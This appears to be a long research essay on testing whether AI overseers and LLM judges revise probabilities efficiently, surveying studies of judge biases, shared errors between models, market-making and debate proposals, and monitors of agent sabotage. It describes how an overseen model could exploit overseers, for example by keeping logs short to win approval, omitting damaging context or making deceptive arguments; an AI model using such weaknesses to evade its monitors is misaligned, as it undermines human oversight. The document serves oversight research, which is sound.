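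An event study can easily miss a small response. MacKinlay calculated that with 20 companies and a standard deviation of 2% in abnormal returns, a test at the 5% significance level has a 99% chance of detecting an abnormal return of 2%, but only a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.5%. If the standard deviation is 4%, the chance of detecting an abnormal return of 0.5% is only 42%, even with 200 companies.

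Measuring over a longer period also makes a response harder to detect, because other news arrives in the meantime. With 50 companies and an abnormal return of 1%, the chance of detection is 94% with daily data, 35% with weekly and 12% with monthly.

### An event study of an overseer

The same method could work for an AI overseer. The event would be a dated disclosure, such as a test result, a log of what a program did, or an argument from another model, and the response would be the revision in *p*. Economists can never observe the same share on the same day without the announcement, but a tester can run two copies of the overseer on the same case. She can give one the real disclosure and the other an uninformative one, such as a log of the same length from an unrelated routine. If that isn't practical, she can pair each case with a similar one.

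1. Record the overseer's probability, *p*₀.
2. Give one copy the real disclosure and the other the uninformative one.
3. Record both probabilities immediately, before anything else arrives. Call the informed copy's probability *p*₁.
4. Let the informed copy continue its work, with whatever evidence would normally come next, and record *p*₂.
5. Check whether the disclosure or the first revision, *p*₁ − *p*₀, predicts the later revision, *p*₂ − *p*₁.

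Suppose a real log raises the reviewer's probability of a flaw by an average of 12 points, and an uninformative log raises it by 4. The abnormal revision is the difference, 8 points. The 4-point increase is also a finding, because a log with no information should not change the average probability. A model trained to get its work approved would learn to keep its logs short to avoid that increase.

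The tester must not choose later evidence based on what she knows about the case. If she releases further logs only for changes she knows are flawed, the reviewer's estimated probabilities of a flaw will rise predictably even if the reviewer makes no error.

As with earnings, whether a result is good or bad news depends on what the overseer expected. The overseer learns little from a passed test if almost every change passes it. The tester therefore needs to estimate how often flawed and sound changes pass, preferably from earlier cases.

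### An overseer that moves too little

Suppose the reviewer gives each of 1,000 changes a 10% chance of being flawed, and 100 of them are flawed. Engineers then run a stress test, which 200 changes fail. The reviewer adjusts its estimates in the right direction but only half as far as it should, then makes the rest of the adjustment when it rereads the results the next day.

| | Failed the test | Passed the test |
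|---|---|---|
| Changes | 200 | 800 |
| Flawed | 80 | 20 |
| Reviewer's *p*₀ | 10% | 10% |
| Right probability after the test | 40% | 2.5% |
| Reviewer's *p*₁ | 25% | 6.25% |
| Reviewer's *p*₂ | 40% | 2.5% |
| Later drift | +15 points | −3.75 points |

The later drift averages zero over all 1,000 changes, so the tester will miss it unless she separates the changes that failed from those that passed. She can also fit the regression

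*p*₂ − *p*₁ = *a* + *b*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + error.

An efficient overseer has *b* = 0. Here *b* = 1, because each first revision is followed by another of the same size in the same direction. An overseer that overreacts has a negative *b*. If the reviewer had first moved to 46% and 1% before settling at 40% and 2.5%, *b* would have been about −0.17.

Until the reviewer takes the test result into account, a challenger that has read it can buy tickets on the changes that failed and sell tickets on those that passed. Its average profit is 6 points per case, well above the 2-point tolerance in the earlier example.

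A tester can detect an error with fewer cases by using revisions instead of outcomes, because revisions vary less. If the reviewer's later revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tester needs about 196 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 2 points. An outcome with a 10% probability has a standard deviation of 30 points, so detecting an error of the same size from outcomes takes about nine times as many cases.

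But if the reviewer never moves from 25%, there is no drift to find. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, offers a way to catch this error without knowing outcomes. It asks a model for its initial probability and for how likely the evidence would be in each possible case, then compares the model's final probability with the result of Bayes' rule. Suppose the reviewer answers that 10% of changes are flawed, that 80% of flawed changes fail the stress test, and that 13.3% of sound ones do. These answers imply a 40% probability that a change that failed is flawed, so a reviewer that gives 25% contradicts its own answers.

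The tester should give the overseer both weak and strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If an overseer does the same, the two errors could cancel out in a regression that pools weak and strong evidence.

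### Revisions that follow a pattern

Even without controlled disclosures, a tester can look for patterns in a record of the overseer's probabilities over time. If a forecaster uses information well, successive forecasts of the same event should fluctuate randomly. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments that forecasters made to such forecasts between 1978 and 1982. They found that the forecasters took in new information slowly, as if they disliked making large, sudden changes.

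Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices were correlated with earlier revisions. The correlation should have been zero, but it was positive in 50 of 51 tests. A monitor watching a long task might show the same pattern, raising its estimate from 5% to 8%, then 12%, then 17%. One such sequence could result from a run of bad news. But if increases are usually followed by more increases, the monitor should have raised its estimate more at the start.

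The level of a probability can also predict where it will go next. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) regressed the change in a model's belief on its starting belief. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which they call *belief entrenchment*. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on debatable opinions from an online forum, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step.

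The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned by itself. On the paper decisions, where the model acted much like an overseer, the average slope was 0.086, so a model that started at 80% would tend to rise about 2.6 points more per step than one that started at 50%. Asking models to think critically barely reduced the average slope across all the experiments, from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasting questions, where outcomes were available, set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores.

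No outside evidence arrived during this reasoning. When it does arrive, models may make the opposite mistake and react too strongly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose successive batches of experiments in chemistry and biology. All five overreacted to the results, even when the prompt gave them detailed background knowledge, and their beliefs changed most after the first batch. An overseer could therefore change its beliefs too little while it reasons and too much when it reads a new log, so the tester should check both situations.

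Akke and colleagues also found that measurement noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact. If a reading happens to be too high, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. Suppose an overseer's true probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, and each reading adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The regression of changes on starting beliefs will have a slope of about −0.06, although the true slope is zero. Akke and colleagues confirmed the effect on a simulated ideal reasoner and removed it by using the previous reading to adjust the slope. Their models still overreacted after this adjustment.

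This kind of noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. But it could hide under-reaction in an overseer, because language models often give slightly different probabilities when asked the same question twice. To keep the two revisions from sharing noise, a tester can ask for *p*₁ twice and use a different answer to calculate each revision.

### How far a probability should move in total

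*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be growing more certain. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast probability *p*, and *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For an efficient forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

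To see why, let the probability move from *p* to *p*′. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

When the forecaster is at *p*, the factor 2*p* − 1 is already fixed, and *p*′ averages *p* because nobody can predict the direction of the revision. The right side therefore averages zero at every step, and so does its total over any number of steps.

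If a reviewer's probability goes from 0.10 to 0.40 and back to 0.10, its movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The reviewer's uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so there is no reduction in uncertainty and all of the movement is excess.

This can happen without the reviewer making a mistake. For example, it may have seen a failed stress test and then learned that the testing machine was faulty. The equality holds on average over all the paths the reviewer could have taken, but most single paths don't satisfy it. Suppose the reviewer responds correctly to the stress test in the earlier example, and engineers then take a closer look at the changes that failed. The closer look lowers the correct probability to 10% in half of these cases and raises it to 70% in the other half.

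| Path | Share of cases | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.40 → 0.10 | 10% | 0.1800 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 0.10 → 0.40 → 0.70 | 10% | 0.1800 | −0.1200 | +0.30 |
| 0.10 → 0.025 | 80% | 0.0056 | 0.0656 | −0.06 |
| Average | | 0.0405 | 0.0405 | 0 |

This reviewer is efficient, even though every path has too much movement or too little. The many changes that pass the test, with too little movement, balance the few that cause large swings. A tester who looked only at the large swings would wrongly conclude that the reviewer overreacts.

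A single path is strong evidence that a reviewer isn't rational only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 0.10 and eventually learns the truth, there is at most a 5% chance that her movement will exceed about 1.64. A reviewer would have to go from 0.10 to 0.40 and back ten times to exceed this. For a test on many paths, they suggest relying on the usual statistics only once total movement reaches at least 3, which would take about 75 cases in the example.

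The reviewer that moved only half as far as it should, and caught up the next day, fails this test because its average movement is 0.01125, half the average reduction in its uncertainty (0.0225). Augenblick and Rabin found the opposite error in more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 world events from 2011 to 2014. Their movement was 20% greater than their reduction in uncertainty, and people who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, the movement in prices nearly equalled the reduction in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

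Noise inflates this measure too, as Augenblick and Rabin point out. If each reading has a random error of 5 percentage points, the errors add an average of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the movement at every step. That is small compared with the 0.09 added by a swing from 0.10 to 0.40, but if a monitor reports a probability 100 times during a task, the errors add about 0.5 in total.

### What an overseer can pass without knowing

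A reviewer that gives every change a 10% chance of being flawed, and never revises that estimate, passes all the tests of its revisions. It has no revisions to correlate, and its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero. Adding the outcome as a last revision, to 0 or 1, doesn't necessarily help. If 10% of the changes are flawed, this last movement averages 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which equals the reduction in uncertainty.

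These tests therefore catch an overseer that misuses information, but not one that lacks it or ignores it completely. Augenblick and Rabin consider this limitation reasonable in some situations because a rational person can miss a piece of news, but that reason is weaker when the overseer was given the stress-test result. The event study with controlled disclosures works better in that case, because the tester knows the result was informative and can see whether the overseer responded.

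The movement test also misses predictable revisions that start at 50%, because the factor 2*p* − 1 is zero there. A forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% would pass at that step. The tester can catch this by checking whether the average revision is zero at each starting probability.

### Letting an adversary choose the evidence

In the tests so far, the evidence either appeared on its own or came from the tester. A stronger test would let a capable model search for the evidence that changes the overseer's judgment most. *AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) proposes training a model in roughly this way. The model predicts what a human judge will eventually believe about a question, and an adversary then offers an argument chosen to move the judge's belief as far as possible from that prediction. They repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. After training,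 the developer keeps the model and discards the adversary.

Suppose the judge is an engineer, and the question is whether a code change has a serious flaw. The model predicts that her final probability of a flaw will be 10%. The adversary points out that two parts of the program can write to the same file at once, which would raise her probability to 40%. In the next round, the adversary shows that a lock prevents this, and her probability falls to 12%. With enough training, the model learns to predict 12% from the start, and it still predicts 12% after the adversary brings up the file problem. Its prediction already accounts for someone mentioning the lock later, so the adversary gains nothing by raising the problem.

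The name comes from an analogy with a *market maker*, a trader who posts prices at which others can buy and sell. Some traders may be able to bet on an event and also change its probability. If the price stays stable while they are free to trade, it must already reflect everything they could do. Similarly, a stable prediction already reflects every argument the adversary can find. This property is efficiency of revisions, with the adversary as the challenger.

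Hubinger stresses that the adversary must optimize only its next argument. An adversary that planned ahead could collect more reward by giving out its information in tiny pieces. A tester could look for one form of this with the movement test, since an adversary that keeps pushing the judge's estimate up and down will produce more movement than reduction in uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that the predictions are about the judge's final belief, which may be false. Hubinger accepts that the process could settle on a wrong answer if false arguments convince the judge better than true ones. He suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect how they produced their arguments, so it can earn a reward by exposing its own lies.

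The judge must also be able to reach the right answer from the arguments. A commenter under Hubinger's post compares market making with debate between two AI systems. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, the two sides can halve their disagreement in each round, so after ten rounds the judge has a single addition to check. In market making, the judge may need to see all 1,023 additions. The adversary could shorten this by citing the model's predictions for each half of the list, but the judge would then be relying on answers that nobody had checked.

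### Evidence that leaves something out

A judge can also make mistakes when every argument is true. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a judge's probability starts at 10%. A persuasive claim raises it to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. An AI system rewarded for the immediate effect of its information will make the claim and leave out the context.

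This judge could pass every test of its revisions. In the example, the damaging context is present in a third of the cases where the claim is true. The event happens 20% of the time in those cases and 50% in the others, which averages 40%. If the AI system never mentions the context, 40% is the right answer for a judge that is given only the claim. But the AI system can tell when the context is damaging, and can then predict that the judge's estimate is 20 points too high.

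If the AI system shares context whenever it helps its case, the judge should learn to treat missing context as a bad sign. When the judge hears only the claim, its estimate should go straight to 20%. A tester could check for this in a code reviewer by letting the overseen model choose which logs to disclose in half the cases and choosing them at random in the other half. A reviewer that responds to the same log the same way in both halves is probably too trusting.

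Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a version of market making that is not limited to yes-or-no questions. Copies of the AI system take turns adding information until none can gain by adding more. The evaluator then rewards each contribution according to its value given everything added after it, so a copy that makes a misleading claim risks losing its reward when another copy supplies the context.

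They admit that this can fail when the truth takes a lot of resources to defend. Suppose a true and useful claim has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make, and answering the rebuttal would take resources worth 100 times as much as the claim. The first copy will predict the rebuttal and won't make the claim. They hope to prove that the resulting loss can't exceed the value of the resources needed to defend the right answer, but have not done so.

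### The first experiments with market making

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version. One copy of a language model, the judge, gave a probability that a claim was true, and another copy argued for whatever would shift this probability most. They repeated this until the judge's last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other or it had given ten. The paper compares the accuracy of the judge's first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

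The results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3 models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each set. The average change for OpenAI's models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of them with public weights, did worse on four of the five sets. Gains were generally largest for medium-sized models. Gho and colleagues suggest that small models can't make good use of the arguments and that large ones have less room to improve.

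In Hubinger's proposal, the model predicts a judge's belief, but this experiment has no judge, and the model only revises its own belief. Gho and colleagues measured whether arguments improve answers. Their stopping rule allows the process to end while the probability is still changing by up to 20 points, ten times the tolerance in the code-review example. They also assumed that both copies took part in good faith and did not test deceptive arguments, which are the main concern when the overseen model is the adversary.

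### Contradictions between answers

A tester can find some errors without new evidence by asking the overseer several related questions. Suppose the reviewer gives a change a 10% chance of being flawed and, when asked separately, an 80% chance of being sound. At those odds, a ticket that pays $1 if the change is flawed costs 10 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is sound costs 80 cents. A trader who buys both spends 90 cents and is certain to receive $1. This is *arbitrage*, a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. Unlike the betting tests described earlier, this test doesn't require knowing whether the change was flawed.

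Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for models too capable for people to grade. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and co-authors, measures how serious a contradiction is by the largest profit a trader could guarantee through arbitrage. It treats the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an automatic market maker, which limits the trader's profit by raising its price as she buys. A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01.

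For a question and its opposite, let *u* be the probability of a flaw that the reviewer gives directly, and *v* the one implied by its answer to the opposite question. The guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*uv*) + √((1 − *u*)(1 − *v*))].

With *u* = 0.10 and *v* = 0.20, the profit is about 0.020, so the reviewer fails. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so answers of 1% and 4% give about the same profit (0.010) as answers of 50% and 60%. This suits an overseer of rare but serious failures, for which the difference between 1% and 4% matters a lot.

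The tester can use a similar check to find predictable revisions before any evidence arrives. She asks the reviewer how likely a change is to fail the stress test, and how likely it would think a flaw was after each result. Suppose the reviewer currently puts the probability of a flaw at 10% and the chance of a failed test at 20%. It would raise its estimate to 40% after a failure but keep it at 10% after a pass. Its average estimate after the test would then be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. This is 6 points above its current estimate, so at least one of its answers is wrong. Its mistake is probably that it wouldn't lower its estimate after a pass.

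Contradictions like these show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and a challenger may still be able to predict those errors.

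## Predictable errors already found in AI judges and monitors

One of the simplest ways to catch an AI judge contradicting itself is to show it the same two answers in both orders. If it picks whichever comes first both times, it was wrong once, and we can tell this without knowing which answer is better. Researchers have run this check and similar ones on dozens of models, usually to find out how far to trust them as graders. Their results also show which mistakes a challenger could have predicted, and from what information, though few of the researchers set out to forecast a particular judge's mistakes.

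### The order of the answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four models judge the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position even when the two summaries were swapped for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them.

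Suppose a judge picks the first summary regardless of quality in half of all pairs, and is always right about the other half. If the better summary is equally likely to come first or second, the judge picks the first one in 75 of 100 pairs and is right in 50 of those. It picks the second in the other 25 and is right every time. A challenger with no skill at judging summaries could therefore use only their order and a record of earlier verdicts to estimate that a verdict has a 67% chance of being right if it favors the first summary, and a 100% chance if it favors the second.

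Position bias varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On a standard set of chatbot answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Asking the same question again doesn't expose the bias, because Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very consistent verdicts across runs and still had two of the largest position biases.

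Position bias also varies with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small bias in that study, about 4 percentage points. But on a set of machine-written summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the order changed Haiku's verdict, and in 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary was shown second. A tester who had measured the bias on chatbot answers would have badly underestimated it on summaries.

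### Longer and more elaborate answers

In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, judges chose the longer summary in 74% of the pairs in which they named a winner, although the two summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of its article's length, the average difference shrank to about one word and judges chose the longer summary in 57%. These figures don't show how often the judges were wrong, because a longer summary may be better.

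Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the judge's verdicts can't settle this by themselves. In their model, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1, shown first, to answer 2 is

σ(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂ + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *κ*).

Here *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the judge's preference for elaboration, *κ* is its preference for the first position, and σ converts the total into a probability. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from *c* leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so a tester cannot distinguish a judge biased towards elaboration from an unbiased judge of answers that are better when elaborate from these verdicts alone. The tester also needs either outcomes or pairs in which the same content appears in both forms.

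When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate one, though it marked answers down for obvious padding. Xu and colleagues also tested it on pairs of answers that people had already compared. In one group of pairs, designed so that the worse answer looked attractive, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people had chosen it only 13% of the time. The researchers fitted a simple statistical correction for length and formatting to some pairs and tested it on others, where it raised the model's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. A challenger could have made the same correction from a few labelled examples without knowing anything about the subject of the answers. The correction did not help on ordinary pairs, where people preferred longer answers about as often as the model did.

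Some judges favour concise answers over verbose ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models, which score answers during training, on school-level maths problems. One model based on Llama picked the correct answer 81% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56% of the time when it was the verbose one. An older model, DeBERTa, showed the reverse pattern, with 50% when the correct answer was concise and 84% when it was verbose. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured expanded answers that were no better than the originals, while Claude slightly disfavoured them. Claude still preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one 96% of the time.

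Newer and stronger judges seem less prone to length bias. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges and found that the bias was strong in several cheap models and close to zero in several leading ones, though some of the near-zero results come from a single set of 30 answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. The correlation was about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries, possibly because they were so similar in content that the judges had little except length to go on.

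### A model's own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Anyone who knows which model is judging and which model wrote an answer can therefore predict whether the judge will rank it higher or lower than the other judges do. This doesn't yet show that the judge's errors can be predicted, because the study compares judges with each other and has no independent record of which answers were medically right.

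*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer, because it looks only at answers known to be wrong. Six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, again without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of comparable wrong answers of its own. A developer who has a model check its own work should expect it to miss more errors than its record on other models' work suggests.

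A judge's apparent preference for its own wrong answers may have little to do with authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that these answers tend to be on questions the judge finds hard, where it would judge badly anyway. They repeated four earlier experiments, mostly with older models, and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave the other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant after this comparison. The errors are still predictable, but a challenger would predict them better from whether the judge could have answered the question than from who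 wrote the answer.

Writing style and labels may also contribute to self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task in which models make selections and write no text that could identify them. Self-preference disappeared when the judge wasn't told whose selection it was scoring. The judge gave higher scores to selections labeled as its own and lower scores to those labeled as coming from another source, whether or not the labels were true. In the medical study, however, revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference.

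### Errors that models share

A developer might hope to catch one model's errors by having a second model check them. This works only if the two models tend to be wrong about different things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both are wrong. If the models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong in a share

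*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]

of cases. The first term is what one would expect if the errors were independent.

AI judges' errors can be highly correlated even when the judges come from competing companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs for which the correct choice was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models provided as much as about 3.5 independent judges.

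Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and about 0.75% of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, and about 5.1% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. A panel that calculates its confidence as if the judges were independent will be overconfident by more than 4 percentage points whenever they agree. A challenger can predict this using only the panel's past verdicts and outcomes.

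Choosing judges from different model families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models decide whether fixed claims were true, and measured both their written answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Joint errors may have fallen so little because they depend more on how often each model is wrong than on the correlation. Under the formula, if both models are wrong 20% of the time, the same drop in correlation cuts their joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 cuts them to 4.2%.

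Models seem to make less similar errors when they differ more in ability. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models' errors and those of small open models. This fits the finding of *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A weak overseer's errors may therefore be somewhat independent of those of the other models on a panel, but it also makes more of them. A panel that mixed leading and small models was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

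A difference in ability can make an error predictable. For example, a judge might grade answers by comparing them with its own. If the judge is right 80% of the time and the model it grades is right 95% of the time, they can agree on a right answer in at most 80% of cases and on a wrong one in at most 5%. The judge will therefore give the model a score of 85% or less, and anyone who knows the two error rates can predict that the score is at least 10 points too low.

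Other studies found that different kinds of judge make some of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built for grading. Both tended to give lower grades than human raters did. The language models also made nearly all of the cheaper models' confident mistakes. A tester who used one kind of judge's labels to check the other would have missed most of these errors.

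Shared errors are sometimes predictable. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one 82% of the time on the kinds of claim it had trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 64–66% on new data sets. The detector had access to the models' internal activity, which an outside challenger usually lacks.

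### Confidence that carries little information

Most studies of judges record only verdicts, so there is less evidence about whether the judges' probabilities are right. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested several judges on records of AI agents at work. A small model that checked each record step by step caught at least 94% of three kinds of fault. But it used only four confidence values, and it reported 0.90 89% of the time. Such a judge can be calibrated on average and still fail the exact condition, because any challenger that can tell an obvious fault from a doubtful one will improve on a constant 0.90.

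A developer can correct a confidence value that is consistently too high if the error stays the same from one setting to the next. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that it may not, because a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads. Rates measured on one agent's work may be wrong for another's, for example if the second agent produces much longer records. The argument is mathematical and still needs to be tested with live judges. If it is right, a new model could cause its overseer to make predictable errors that it did not make before, even if the overseer has not changed.

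### Evidence that overseers leave unused

An overseer can also judge badly when it has all the information it needs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked three reasoning models whether pieces of code had security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer.

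For DeepSeek-14B, the smallest of the three, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across all three models, people had graded 34 analyses as incorrect, and the jury gave that grade to only 4 of them. One analysis included the claim that characters marking the end of a text could make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, although the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character, so the flaw could not occur.

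A human expert given the same material agreed with the first set of human grades much more often than the jury did, so the material contained enough evidence for a person to do better. A challenger could have predicted the jury's leniency from a few dozen graded cases, but only if the jury's instructions stayed the same. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it became too strict and graded almost nothing as correct.

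Li and colleagues use this experiment to distinguish between written reasoning that is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and written reasoning that helps a monitor detect its target. They found some evidence relevant to faithfulness in DeepSeek-14B. Removing a pattern of internal activity connected with identifying flaws changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, but the jury still couldn't make good use of the written reasoning.

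The second experiment had the opposite result. The researchers told the model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, and a monitor judged whether the endorsement had swayed the model. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but seven attempts to locate the effect in a specific part of the network failed, so nobody knows whether the written reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 right, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. A tester can find out whether access to reasoning improves an overseer by running it on the same cases with and without the reasoning.

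The three weak monitors in the study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also left evidence unused. Their ratings of sabotage improved after they exchanged views, even though they received no new information about the agent. In a separate task, models estimating the number of discs in a jar improved when they saw only each other's numbers, but improved more when they could discuss them. A challenger with the same records might have found what the monitors missed, but the study didn't test whether a challenger could predict which ratings were too low.

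### The test that is still missing

None of these studies had a stronger model predict a monitor's errors on new cases, and no published study appears to have done so. Several existing data sets could support a first attempt. A researcher would give a strong model the original material and the overseer's verdicts, hide the correct answers, and test whether the model predicts those answers more accurately than the overseer did.

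| Data set | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues' judgments | 21 judges on thousands of cases with reference labels | Probabilities, and labels that challengers can't have seen in training |
| Hossain and colleagues' judgments | Weak and leading models on the same pairs | Probabilities, fresh answers and a natural mix of cases |
| Li and colleagues' security analyses | Reasoning, jury grades and human grades for each case | Enough cases, since there are at most 59 per model |
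| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' agent records | Ratings by three monitors, with and without discussion | Enough cases and a realistic rate of sabotage, since half of the 50 records contain it |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' football forecasts | Probabilities recorded before 44 World Cup events, with betting-market prices from the same time | Any oversight task, and equal information for both sides |

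The football forecasts come closest to the right design, because nobody could have known the results when the models answered. A researcher can use the market as the challenger and regress the models' errors on the difference between the market's prices and the models' forecasts. The models' agreed forecasts were about as accurate as the market's prices, but the prices might still predict the models' errors. The prices also reflected about a year of news that the models had never seen, so if they did predict the errors, this would show that the models lacked information, not that they had misused what they had. The sample of 44 events is also too small to detect anything but a large effect.

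### Whether capable agents could stay overconfident

The errors above might disappear as models improve. Writers on AI risk have debated whether an AI system could be capable enough to be dangerous and still be predictably overconfident. Some worry that such a system, even without bad intentions, could build a more powerful successor or some other dangerous technology because it wrongly believes that doing so is safe.

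A sceptic replied that any agent capable enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct for it, as people can when it matters. If an agent were overconfident about everything, almost any experiment would give it evidence of the error. The sceptic expected a capable agent to make poor predictions in areas with little data, but thought it implausible that it would remain overconfident in every area.

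The other side answered that an agent can learn from its mistakes without learning from them as well as possible. The most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, because calibration is only one of many useful skills and takes effort that could go elsewhere. An agent might know it is overconfident and still be unable to fix this without losing some other ability. One participant gave about a 30% chance that the first dangerous systems would learn from experience much less efficiently than people do.

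This participant agreed that an agent could correct its errors on any class of question by collecting past cases, testing itself on them and adjusting its estimates. But predictable errors would remain if outcomes were harder for the agent to obtain than for people, if people spotted a subcategory of cases that the agent hadn't noticed, or if a class of question the agent had never worked on suddenly became important.

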